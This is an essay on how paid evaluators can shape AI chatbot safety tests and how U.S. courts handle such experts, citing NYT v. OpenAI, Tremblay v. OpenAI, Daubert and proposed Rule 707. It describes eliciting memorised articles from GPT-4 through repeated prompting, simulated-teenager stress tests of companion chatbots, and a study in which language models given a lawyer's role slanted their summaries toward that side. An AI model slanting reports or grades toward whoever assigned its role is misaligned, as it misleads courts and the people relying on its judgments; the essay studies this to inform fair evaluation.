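An evaluator can help the payer without falsifying anything. A test of a chatbot involves at least seven choices: the harm to look for, the simulated user, the prompts, the number of tries, the model version and settings, the line between harmful and harmless, and the runs to report. A plaintiff's evaluator and a developer's evaluator could make only defensible choices and still report failure rates that differ more than a hundredfold. Nobody appears to have measured how much their choices differ in practice, but the possible effect of each choice can be estimated with simple arithmetic. The two sides in the copyright litigation against OpenAI have accused each other of distorting the evidence through several of these choices.

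### The harm, the user and the prompts

Suppose a family's law firm and the maker of a companion chatbot (an app designed to act as a friend or partner) each hire an evaluator. Each evaluator runs 200 simulated conversations in which an adult or a second language model plays a teenager talking to the chatbot.

The family's evaluator checks whether the chatbot encourages the teenager to withdraw from friends and parents, while the developer's evaluator checks whether it gives instructions for self-harm. A chatbot could often fail the first test and almost never fail the second. Both choices are reasonable, since the first matches the family's claim and the second covers the most obvious danger.

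The payer, rather than the evaluator, may decide how a test defines harm. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over an evaluation's framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from authority over its content, such as the individual tasks. In a 2025 joint test by national AI safety institutes, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. A law firm or developer could divide the work in a similar way, defining the harm itself and hiring an evaluator only to write and run the conversations. Its interest would then shape the test before the evaluator starts.

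The choice of simulated users can change the result even if both evaluators look for the same harm. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's teenage users are severely lonely, and the chatbot fails in 10% of conversations with them and 0.5% of conversations with other teenagers. The family's evaluator simulates only severely lonely teenagers, because the client was one, and should find a failure rate of about 10%. The developer's evaluator simulates a typical mix of teenage users and should find about 1% (0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5%). The 10% figure better reflects the danger the client faced, while the 1% figure better reflects how often the product fails among all its teenage users. Either figure is misleading if the report doesn't say which teenagers it describes.

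An evaluator can make finer adjustments through the prompts. The simulated teenager can mention suicide in the first message or hint at it in the fortieth, and can accept or dismiss a suggestion to call a crisis line. The family's evaluator might reuse the client's messages, which makes the test realistic for that client. The developer's evaluator could fairly reply that few users write such messages, and could use more common ones instead.

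### The prompts in New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In an exhibit to the complaint, The New York Times (2023) presented 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. Each prompt was the opening of an article, and GPT-4's continuation included long passages identical to the original. One prompt was seven words long, while others ran to several paragraphs. The newspaper included the prompt, the reply and the original text for each example, but did not state in the exhibit's introduction how many attempts it took to get these replies.

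OpenAI challenged the exhibit two months later. In a motion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), it alleged that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, this person needed tens of thousands of attempts and exploited a bug with deceptive prompts to get "highly anomalous results".

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), The New York Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false." It said it had to prompt GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains its models on. The longest prompts in the exhibit are longer than "a few words or sentences" suggests.

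Both accounts of the method could be largely true, since someone could have sent thousands of ordinary article openings to GPT-4 and kept the best results. The number of attempts matters little to the claim that GPT-4 had memorised Times articles, because a model would not reproduce several paragraphs by luck. It matters much more to the claim that ChatGPT gives readers a substitute for the newspaper. OpenAI argued that people do not use its products that way, and the newspaper pointed to reports of users getting around paywalls.

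The exhibit doesn't show how common the copying was. If the newspaper made 20,000 attempts, the success rate was 0.5% if they produced only these 100 examples, but 25% if they produced 5,000 and the newspaper chose the 100 clearest. In March 2026 OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the expert consultant who had worked on it for the newspaper, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

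### How many tries

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an evaluator who keeps trying will probably find a failure eventually. Let *p* be the chance that one conversation contains a failure. The chance that it contains none is 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

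P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tries, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Failure rate per conversation | 20 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 3,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

If a system fails with probability *p* on each try, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If GPT-4 had copied an article in one attempt in 10,000, about 30,000 attempts would probably have produced an example. OpenAI's objection that the newspaper made "tens of thousands of attempts" is therefore serious if the newspaper was trying to show that copying was common.

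An evaluator hired by the developer can favor it by stopping a test early. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 20 conversations has an 82% chance of finding nothing, and the developer can then truthfully announce that its chatbot passed every test. But 20 conversations without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%. Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 conversations without a failure.

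Searching hard for a rare failure is legitimate, because a chatbot that fails in 1% of a million conversations with teenagers fails 10,000 times. The problem arises when a complaint describes one failure in 300 test conversations and leaves out the 299 that went well, or when a developer reports no failures without saying how few conversations it tested.

The formula also assumes that each try has the same chance of failure. If an evaluator rewrites the prompt after every safe reply, they get better at provoking a bad one, and the chance of failure rises during the test. If the settings make the chatbot's replies nearly identical, repeating a prompt adds almost nothing. The number of tries means little unless the evaluator also reports whether the prompts changed.

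### Which version, and through which door

Developers update chatbots often, so the date of a test can determine its result. At some point OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. In the copyright litigation, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over 88 million output logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the filter works, the older logs show more copying than newer ones, so logs from one period would misstate how much the product copied in the other.

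When a family sues a developer, alleging that its chatbot harmed their teenager, the relevant version is the one the teenager used. The developer's evaluator may test the current version and honestly report that it is safe, but that is no evidence about the version the teenager used a year earlier. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, the family's evaluator may have to test a similar one or rely on conversations the family saved.

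An evaluator also has to choose between the public app and a developer interface, which lets software send prompts directly to the model. The developer interface makes it easy to run thousands of conversations, but it can bypass safeguards that exist only in the app. In an early 2024 test of election information, a group of more than 40 experts called the AI Democracy Projects built a software portal to put voters' questions to five models, and rated 130 replies (*AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows*, 2024). Soon afterward, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to its chatbot Claude would trigger a pop-up sending users to the voting site TurboVote. A test through a portal would probably miss such a pop-up, because the pop-up is part of the app, not the model's reply.

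A family suing over the app should therefore test the app itself if it can. The developer interface is better if the claim concerns a model that other companies build into their own products. An evaluator hired by the developer could make the opposite mistake by testing the app with every optional protection switched on, including parental controls that the family never used.

The payer's interest could also affect the choice of account. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* describes testing voters' questions on a free ChatGPT account, on Google's AI in a private browsing window, and on Google's AI with the browsing history of someone sceptical about elections. For a companion chatbot, the important difference may be between a new account and one with months of stored conversations. Testing a new account is quicker and easier for the other side to reproduce, but it cannot show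 whether the chatbot becomes less careful as a relationship develops.

### Thirty borderline conversations

Suppose the two evaluators agree on every earlier choice and grade the same 200 conversations. Both find 10 clearly harmful and 160 clearly harmless. The other 30 are borderline. In one of them, the teenager writes that nobody at school would notice if she disappeared, and the chatbot replies warmly that it would notice, but doesn't suggest that she talk to anyone else. The family's evaluator grades the reply as harmful because it encourages her to depend on the chatbot. The developer's evaluator grades it as harmless because it is kind and contains no dangerous advice.

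If *s* is the share of the borderline conversations that an evaluator grades as harmful, then

reported failure rate = (10 + 30*s*) / 200

| Borderline conversations graded harmful | Total graded harmful | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 10 | 20 | 10% |
| 15 | 25 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 40 | 20% |

The family's evaluator can report a rate four times as high as the developer's from the same transcripts. With 200 conversations, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 9% around the lower rate and 15% to 26% around the higher one. Running more conversations would narrow both intervals without closing the gap, making the two evaluators look even more certain of their different answers.

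The two evaluators still agree on 170 of the 200 conversations, or 85%, but most of that agreement comes from the many harmless conversations. Chance alone would produce agreement on 77% (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95), so kappa is only (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. Reporting only the percentage of agreement would hide how little the evaluators agree about harm.

A test's failure rate can depend heavily on how failure is defined. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. On elections, 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. A critic could accurately cite the first figure and a developer the second.

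Being hired by one side is most likely to influence the 30 borderline grades, since experts seem to favor that side more when the evidence is ambiguous. Each grade moves the rate by half a percentage point. If the family's evaluator changed six of them after working with the law firm, the rate would rise by three points, and a reader who saw only the final rate could not tell.

### Which runs the evaluator reports

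The developer's evaluator can lower the rate further by counting replies instead of conversations. Suppose each of the 200 conversations contains 50 chatbot replies, and each harmful conversation contains exactly one harmful reply. The family's evaluator can report harm in 20% of conversations (40 of 200), and the developer's can report it in 0.1% of replies (10 of 10,000). The first rate is 200 times the second. The borderline grades account for a factor of four and the unit of counting for a factor of 50.

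Reporting only some runs has a smaller effect if the runs differ only by chance. Suppose the true rate is 10% and an evaluator runs five batches of 200 conversations. The batches' rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The highest batch would average about 12.5% and the lowest about 7.5%, by the same formula as for a lawyer who picks the most favourable of five experts. But evaluators often change the prompts or the simulated user between batches, which can make the rates vary far more. A firm that reports only the batch with the most damaging prompts can raise the reported rate by much more than 2.5 points.

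A law firm may be able to keep the other batches private. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors suing over the use of their books attached ChatGPT's summaries of those books to their complaint, and OpenAI asked for all the prompts and outputs, including those that did not support the authors. A magistrate judge sided with OpenAI because the company could not replicate the tests without the exact prompts and account settings, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025). In August 2024 the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, overruled him and protected the settings and the negative results. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that she treated them as opinion work product, which is material that reveals a lawyer's thinking about a case and has almost absolute protection from disclosure. Another judge in the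 same federal district followed her reasoning in a 2025 case against Anthropic, according to Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026).

The protection makes sense for lawyers, who need to investigate a weak case without handing the results to the other side. But it also hides how many tests the lawyers ran, which is the most important number for interpreting a failure rate.

Developers have a different advantage because they hold the records of what real users saw. The newspapers suing OpenAI sought a sample of 20 million conversations to learn how often ChatGPT had reproduced news articles in practice. OpenAI objected to Judge Wang's order to produce the sample. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) says the newspapers concede that more than 99.99% of it is unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's outputs. The remainder could still include almost 2,000 relevant conversations.

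The newspapers now say the sample itself is unreliable. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of making billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them, and of replacing millions of the logs they had requested with others. They asked the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. These are one side's allegations, and the missing logs would distort the result only if they contained more or less copying than the logs that remained. In that case, the sample's size would not correct the distortion.

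### Would an AI grader be neutral?

Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade conversations because a model can read thousands of transcripts for little money. A model also does not benefit from repeat work or form relationships with the lawyers, and the other side can run the same model with the same instructions to check whether the grades match. But the evaluator still chooses the model and writes the instructions, and either choice could favour the payer.

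*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* tested how assigning a model a role affects its summaries of court rulings. Two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, summarised 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each model summarised every ruling four times, once as a judge, once as a lawyer for each side, and once with no role. In a preliminary test, a third model scored o1's summaries for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out compared with a neutral summary from a Swiss law blog. Summaries written as a judge averaged about 6.5. Those written as a defence lawyer or as a lawyer in a private dispute scored about half a point higher, an effect size of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 when calculated from the study's variance estimates. Those written as a prosecutor, with instructions to consider evidence for both sides, scored only 0.15 points higher than the judge summaries.

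The evidence that the models chose facts to help their side is weaker. For each summary, two other models calculated the share of facts favourable to the defence that it included, minus the share of unfavourable facts. One grader's figures were 1.2 percentage points for defence lawyers' summaries and 0.1 for prosecutors', and the other's were 4.1 and 1.9. The gap is in the expected direction but small, and summaries by models given no role favoured the defence more than the defence lawyers' summaries did.

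Human readers saw a clearer difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training reviewed ten of the cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The instructions may explain much of this difference, since they required the defence lawyer to set out arguments for the client and rebut the other side.

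The study used AI graders to test AI summarisers, and the graders' scores sometimes conflicted. In private disputes, one grader scored summaries written for the plaintiff as favouring the plaintiff by 2.2 points, while the other scored them as favouring the opposing side by 1.9. An evaluator who tried both graders could keep whichever suited the client. Trying another human expert takes a lawyer time and money, but an evaluator can try ten models or ten versions of the instructions in an afternoon. AI graders may therefore reduce drift while making selection much faster and cheaper.

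Leaving the client's name out of the instructions may not prevent role effects. The researchers warn that a model could infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adjust its summaries to match, though they did not test this. A law firm's account might contain months of drafts for plaintiffs. Grading in a fresh session without access to that history would remove one obvious clue.

Summarising a ruling is also different from deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. A more direct experiment would have a model grade the same 200 conversations three times under the same rule, changing only whether the instructions mention the family's lawyers, the developer's lawyers or no client. Any consistent difference in the grades would therefore be drift. The experiment would cost little, and the grades for the 30 borderline conversations would deserve the closest attention.

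## What do the court rules do about a paid evaluator?

American courts rarely exclude an expert because one side pays them. A judge examines the expert's method, and the jury decides how much the payment matters. The judge's review screens out an evaluator who has no method or who claims more than a test can support. But an evaluator who makes a series of defensible choices that all help the client will usually get to testify. The disclosure rules also let the client's lawyers hide less helpful evaluators.

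### From Daubert to the 2023 rule

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted scientific evidence if the expert's field generally accepted the technique. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Court made trial judges gatekeepers who must decide whether an expert's reasoning is reliable before a jury hears it.

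In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, and that appeal courts should normally defer to that decision.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on skill or experience instead of science. Much like a grader, the expert in that case checked a burst tyre for four signs of misuse by its owner, and he blamed a defect unless he found at least two. The tyre showed traces of all four, but he used his own judgment to dismiss each as insignificant, so his two-sign rule was less objective than it looked. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony.

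Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the test, and the U.S. Code's *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence* (2023) prints it with notes by the committee that drafted it. The side offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

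The committee added the words "more likely than not" in December 2023. Many judges had been letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method properly, which the committee said misapplied the rule. It also reworded the last requirement so that an opinion cannot go beyond what the method supports. An evaluator who grades 30 of 100 chatbot replies as dangerous may report that result, but not that the chatbot endangers 30% of its teenage users, because the test measured replies to prompts the evaluator chose.

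### A chatbot test under the Daubert factors

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court listed five factors for judges to consider. None is decisive, and a judge may ignore any that does not fit the expert's field.

| Factor | What a judge could ask about a chatbot test | What would help the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can someone else repeat the test and check the result? | Saved prompts, outputs, settings and model version |
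| Peer review | Have other researchers examined the method? | A published grading rule, even if the test is new |
| Error rate | How often does the grader mislabel a conversation? | Results on conversations that a separate panel has graded |
| Standards and controls | Who fixed the prompts, the number of tries and the grading rule, and when? | A written plan dated before the first run |
| General acceptance | Do others in the field test chatbots this way? | Similar tests by developers or public institutes |

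An evaluator who keeps a full failure record can meet the testing factor fairly easily, unless the developer has withdrawn the model. The peer review factor is harder to meet because chatbots change faster than journals publish. Simulated users are common in AI research, which helps with general acceptance but does not show that this evaluator's simulated teenager behaves like a real one.

The error rate may be the most revealing factor. Suppose a panel of clinicians considers 20 of 1,000 conversations harmful. The evaluator catches 18 of the 20 but also marks 5% of the 980 harmless ones, or 49, as harmful. It reports 67 harmful conversations, or 6.7%, when the panel would report 2%. The evaluator agrees with the panel on about 95% of the conversations, but 73% of those it reports as harmful are false alarms. A judge should therefore ask what share of the reported conversations are false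 alarms, as well as for the overall accuracy. The two sides may still dispute the panel's grades, which are also matters of judgment.

The committee's notes to the 2000 version of the rule say that judges are more likely to exclude an expert whose inquiry is subjective and controversial. That objection applies more strongly to a grade such as "encourages emotional dependence" than to a finding that a chatbot gave a false licence number. But the committee also reviewed the decisions since *Daubert* and found that exclusion was the exception, so weakness on one or two factors would probably not keep a chatbot test from a jury.

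### Research made for a lawsuit

After the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back, the federal appeals court in California excluded the families' experts again in 1995. It asked whether the experts had based their opinions on research done independently of the lawsuit or had developed them to testify. Research that predates a lawsuit is easier to trust because no litigant paid for the answer. Experts without such research could still point to peer review or other objective support, but the court found that these experts had not.

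Judges have used the question mainly to decide how closely to examine an expert. In *Johnson v. Manitowoc Boom Trucks* (2007), another appeals court allowed a judge to apply the *Daubert* factors more strictly to an engineer who testified for a living. In *Lust v. Merrell Dow* (1996), the expert had published his theory, but the court did not treat the article as independent because he was already a professional witness for plaintiffs when he published it.

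The 1995 court made an exception for fields that exist largely to serve the courts, such as fingerprint analysis. AI evaluation probably does not qualify, because developers, universities and regulators test chatbots for other reasons. An evaluator who had published a test before being contacted by any lawyer would have an advantage over one commissioned by a law firm. Some of the testers cited in Florida's complaint had apparently published theirs before any such contact.

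But some necessary research would never happen without a lawsuit. A family may need a test of the exact version of the chatbot their child used, with prompts based on the child's messages. The evaluator can best answer the objection that the work was done for the lawsuit by using a method that predates the case and changing only the chatbot version and prompts. Independence from the lawsuit is also a poor guide to neutrality. An advocacy group may have tested a product for years because it wants the product banned, and a developer's routine safety research also predates the suit, even though the developer has an interest in the results.

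### Why partiality usually goes to the jury

Rule 702 does not require an expert to be impartial. Nearly every expert witness is paid, so excluding paid experts would leave both sides with almost none. Jurors are used to considering whether a witness has something to gain. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". An expert need not be right to testify, since the committee's notes in the U.S. Code allow competing methods from the same field.

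This works less well when the partiality is built into the method. The two evaluators who disagreed about 30 borderline conversations, for example, reported failure rates of 5% and 20%. If both used accepted methods, a judge could admit testimony from both. Jurors would learn from cross-examination who paid each evaluator, but not how far to adjust either figure.

A judge can sometimes treat an expert's one-sided choices as a fault in the method. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a statistician in litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, reasoning that picking analyses for their results is an unreliable way to apply even a valid method. A judge who follows this approach need only ask whether the expert applied the same rule to helpful and unhelpful material, and does not have to guess at anyone's motives.

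That question exposes drift better than it exposes selection. An evaluator whose judgment shifted after being hired may have graded similar conversations differently in earlier, unpaid work. Opposing lawyers can find the inconsistency, much as the defendants in the silica litigation found doctors who had read the same people's X-rays in two ways. An evaluator who has always been severe will show no inconsistency, even if a law firm chose them for that severity, because their grades do apply a strict standard evenly.

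### Eleven experts on social media

Judge Carolyn Kuhl applied these ideas to eleven paid experts in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). Young users and their parents had sued Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and offered the experts' testimony on whether design features such as endless scrolling can harm minors. Lawyers for the companies indicated that excluding this testimony could end the claims of hundreds of plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress* (2025). In September 2025 Kuhl allowed ten of the eleven to testify.

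California state courts use the test from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) instead of Rule 702. A judge excludes an opinion if it is speculative, if the expert's material does not support it, or if experts could not reasonably rely on that kind of material. The judge does not decide which competing opinion is more persuasive.

Kuhl relied heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which an appeals court reversed the exclusion of three experts in a suit over whether diesel exhaust caused a railway worker's lymphoma. No study had reached exactly that conclusion, but the court reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose the chance to be heard in court because the research is unfinished. Families suing over chatbots could make the same argument. The social media companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which the excluded expert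 had relied on one study of a diabetes drug, although the study's authors warned that the result might be a false positive. He had not considered other human studies that found no link.

#### The charge of cherry-picking

The companies accused the plaintiffs' experts of cherry-picking studies to reach "made-for-litigation conclusions". Kuhl refused to judge that charge for the group as a whole and examined each expert's work. Some of the companies' accusations were weak. They said the psychologist Jean Twenge had ignored contrary studies, but she had discussed the one they gave as an example in her report. They also said the neuroscientist Eva Telzer had left out studies, but did not identify them.

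The charge against Gary Goldfield was more substantial. He had omitted one of his own studies, which the companies said contradicted him, and a National Academies report that found too little evidence of harm across the adolescent population. Goldfield testified that he had read the report and disagreed with it. The plaintiffs said he had left out his own study because he limited his review to meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Kuhl accepted this and held that an expert does not have to include every conflicting opinion.

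Goldfield's report, as Kuhl quotes it, weakens the explanation for the missing study. The report also drew on other research, including his own experimental and observational studies, so he could have included a study that was not a meta-analysis. Leaving it out may have been reasonable, but it was his choice, and it helped the party that retained him. Kuhl did not examine whether he had applied his limit evenly.

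The companies suggested that the paediatrician Dimitri Christakis had an interest in promoting the litigation, and the judge answered that possible bias was for the jury to consider. She took a similar view of Telzer and the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, who had been more cautious in the past and said that newer research had changed their opinions. Either new evidence or drift could explain such a change, but a judge applying *Sargon* does not have to decide which.

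#### The product tester and the clinician

Arturo Béjar's work was the closest to an AI harm evaluator's. He had led safety teams at Meta and later returned as a consultant. After that job ended in 2021, he tested whether Instagram's safety features worked as advertised. He wrote no expert report, and his testing had no support in academic literature. Kuhl accepted the testing because internet companies run the same kind of test on their own products. She let him testify about design features and excessive use, but not about whether social media causes mental illness, which he was not qualified to judge.

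An AI harm evaluator could make the same argument, since developers also test chatbots by posing as users. But the ruling is a limited precedent because Kuhl did not have to decide whether Béjar's tests were good enough to prove that the safety features were ineffective. The companies had not asked her to exclude that conclusion.

The one expert Kuhl excluded, Lotte Rubaek, is a Danish psychologist who treats young people who self-harm. Rubaek had not systematically reviewed the research, and the plaintiffs could not show how she concluded from treating patients that features such as notifications cause self-harm. Kuhl held that neither Rubaek's clinical experience nor her place on Meta's panel of suicide experts made up for this.

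Rubaek was also a "nonretained" expert, meaning that she had formed her opinions in the course of her ordinary work. She looked more independent than the academics the plaintiffs had retained, judged by the question from the 1995 *Daubert* ruling. But the academics had written long reports with detailed literature reviews, and she had not. A test of method can therefore favour paid experts, because their fees give them time to document their methods.

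#### How far the ruling reaches

A federal judge might have been stricter. The companies cited a 2023 federal decision that excluded experts who had linked the painkiller acetaminophen to autism and ADHD by analysing those conditions together with other disorders. Kuhl answered that the plaintiffs in her case alleged a wide range of harms, and that the federal decision did not bind her. She also let the experts treat the social media platforms as a group, because the companies had not shown that the platforms differed enough to make this unreliable. By that reasoning, an evaluator who pools results from several chatbots might be allowed to testify that such products can cause harm. A family would still have to prove that a particular company's chatbot had harmed their child.

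Kuhl's ruling did bar Goldfield from testifying about what the companies knew or should have known, and Bagot from testifying about their intentions. In July 2026, before the second trial, she also restricted a defence expert by barring Snap from using parts of a late expert report, according to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026).

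### AI evaluators and proposed Rule 707

No court appears to have published a decision on whether a jury may hear an AI harm evaluator's failure test. A May 2025 ruling in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, concerned related testimony. An Anthropic data scientist had defended a proposed sample size for reviewing conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. A magistrate judge struck out part of her statement because it cited an article with a false title and false authors, errors Claude had introduced while formatting the citation. The ruling did not settle how to test a chatbot.

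When an evaluator uses AI to grade conversations, nobody can cross-examine the model. If the evaluator testifies, the judge can examine the use of the model under Rule 702. But a law firm might have a paralegal run the grading program and offer the grades without an expert. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to cover such evidence. The 2025 version would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

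The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. The committee's chair, Judge Furman, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that members revised the draft in May 2026 but did not send it forward.

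The revised version covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its output, and the other side would have to receive notice. A draft note suggests that judges consider whether anyone independent of the system's developer has evaluated it, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can access it. The note does not list independence from the side offering the evidence as a factor. A law firm that chose the grading model and wrote its instructions could influence the grades far more than the model's developer could.

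Rule 707 is not in force, and the revised draft would need another round of public comment. The committee scheduled a meeting with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

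### What the other side learns about the payer

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a retained expert to write a report that gives the expert's opinions, the reasons for them, and the facts or data considered. The expert must also state the pay for the case and list every other case in which the expert testified at a trial or deposition in the previous four years. A company's lawyer could use this to show a jury, for example, that an evaluator had earned $60,000 from the case and had testified nine times, always for plaintiffs.

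The federal list of past testimony can miss an evaluator's most important financial ties. An evaluator who has advised 20 plaintiffs' firms but never testified has nothing to list. Experts also do not have to estimate the value of future work from the firm that hired them. Opposing lawyers can question them under oath about both the past advising and the future work. The coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco fall under California's rules, which require each side to disclose its experts' hourly and daily fees but do not require the federal list.

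Lawyers' ethics rules in most of the country forbid paying an expert witness a fee that depends on the outcome of the case, according to the American Bar Association. California also forbids payment that depends on what the witness says. These bans do not remove an expert's hope of repeat work. They are aimed at witnesses, so it is less clear how they apply to a consultant who never testifies.

Since 2010, Rule 26 has protected draft reports and most messages between lawyers and the experts they call. The other side can still obtain messages about pay, and about facts or assumptions that the lawyer supplied and the expert used. The rule changed because experts had been avoiding written notes, and some lawyers were hiring one set of experts to discuss the case frankly and another to testify.

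But drift would also be easiest to see by comparing a draft with the final report. Suppose an evaluator counts 10 of the 30 borderline conversations as harmful in a first draft, for a failure rate of 10%. After a call with the family's lawyer, the evaluator counts 25 of them in the final report, and the rate rises to 17.5%. The company ordinarily cannot obtain the draft, though it can have its own evaluator regrade the transcripts, and its lawyers can question the family's evaluator under oath about other ways of grading them.

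### One evaluator in court, four in the files

Rule 26 protects consulting experts even more strongly. The other side can normally obtain their findings only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the evidence no longer exists and nobody can repeat the test. A family suing a chatbot developer might argue that this exception applies if the developer's consultant tested a version the company has since withdrawn.

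Because of this protection, a side can commission several tests and disclose only the evaluator whose findings help its case. Suppose an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous chatbot dangerous and a 20% chance of finding a safe one dangerous. Jurors who start out 50% sure that a chatbot is dangerous should become 80% sure if the law firm picked one evaluator in advance and that evaluator finds it dangerous.

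Now suppose the firm privately consults five evaluators and calls one who found danger. The chance that at least one of the five finds danger is 99.97% (1 − 0.2^5) if the chatbot is dangerous and 67% (1 − 0.8^5) if it is safe. The testimony should therefore make jurors only 60% sure that the chatbot is dangerous (0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.6723)), but jurors who do not know about the other consultations will still think 80% is justified. This calculation assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the correct figure lies between 60% and 80%. A developer can mislead a jury in the same way by consulting several evaluators and calling one who found its product safe.

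A firm can also split a single test between a consultant and a testifying evaluator. The consultant tries hundreds of prompts, and the lawyer gives the evaluator only the 20 that produced bad replies. The evaluator runs them again and truthfully reports a high failure rate. The other side can learn that the lawyer supplied those 20 prompts, but the ones that didn't produce bad replies may stay private, as the negative results did in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. The firm takes some risk, because an evaluator who cannot explain where the prompts came from may be unable to show that the data are sufficient under Rule 702.

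### Experts who answer to the court

Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint an expert instead of relying only on those the parties choose. Both sides may question the appointed expert and still call their own, and in civil cases they usually share the cost of the appointed one. In the best-known example, the federal judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996 for the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. They reported two years later that the evidence did not link implants to the immune diseases that many plaintiffs blamed on them.

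Judges rarely appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in the early 1990s and found that only about a fifth had ever done so. Many judges thought few cases needed an appointed expert, or did not want to interfere with how the two sides presented their evidence. Appointment also doesn't remove the expert's own leanings. If the judge happened to choose an unusually severe evaluator, jurors might trust the grades too much because a court had picked the evaluator.

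England applies a version of the same idea to every expert in a civil case. Under Part 35 of its Civil Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the side that instructs or pays them. The expert's report must summarise those instructions and state that the expert has complied with the duty. A side needs the court's permission to use an expert, and the judge can order both sides to share one. Official guidance forbids fees that depend on the result.

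A formal duty should discourage experts from knowingly shading a report, but it may do less to prevent unintentional bias. The forensic psychologists in the 2013 experiment came from a profession whose guidelines already call for impartiality, and the side that hired them still affected their scores. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a client sued a psychologist who had signed a joint statement that damaged his claim, and the UK Supreme Court ended experts' immunity from such suits. That could make some English experts less willing to concede a point.

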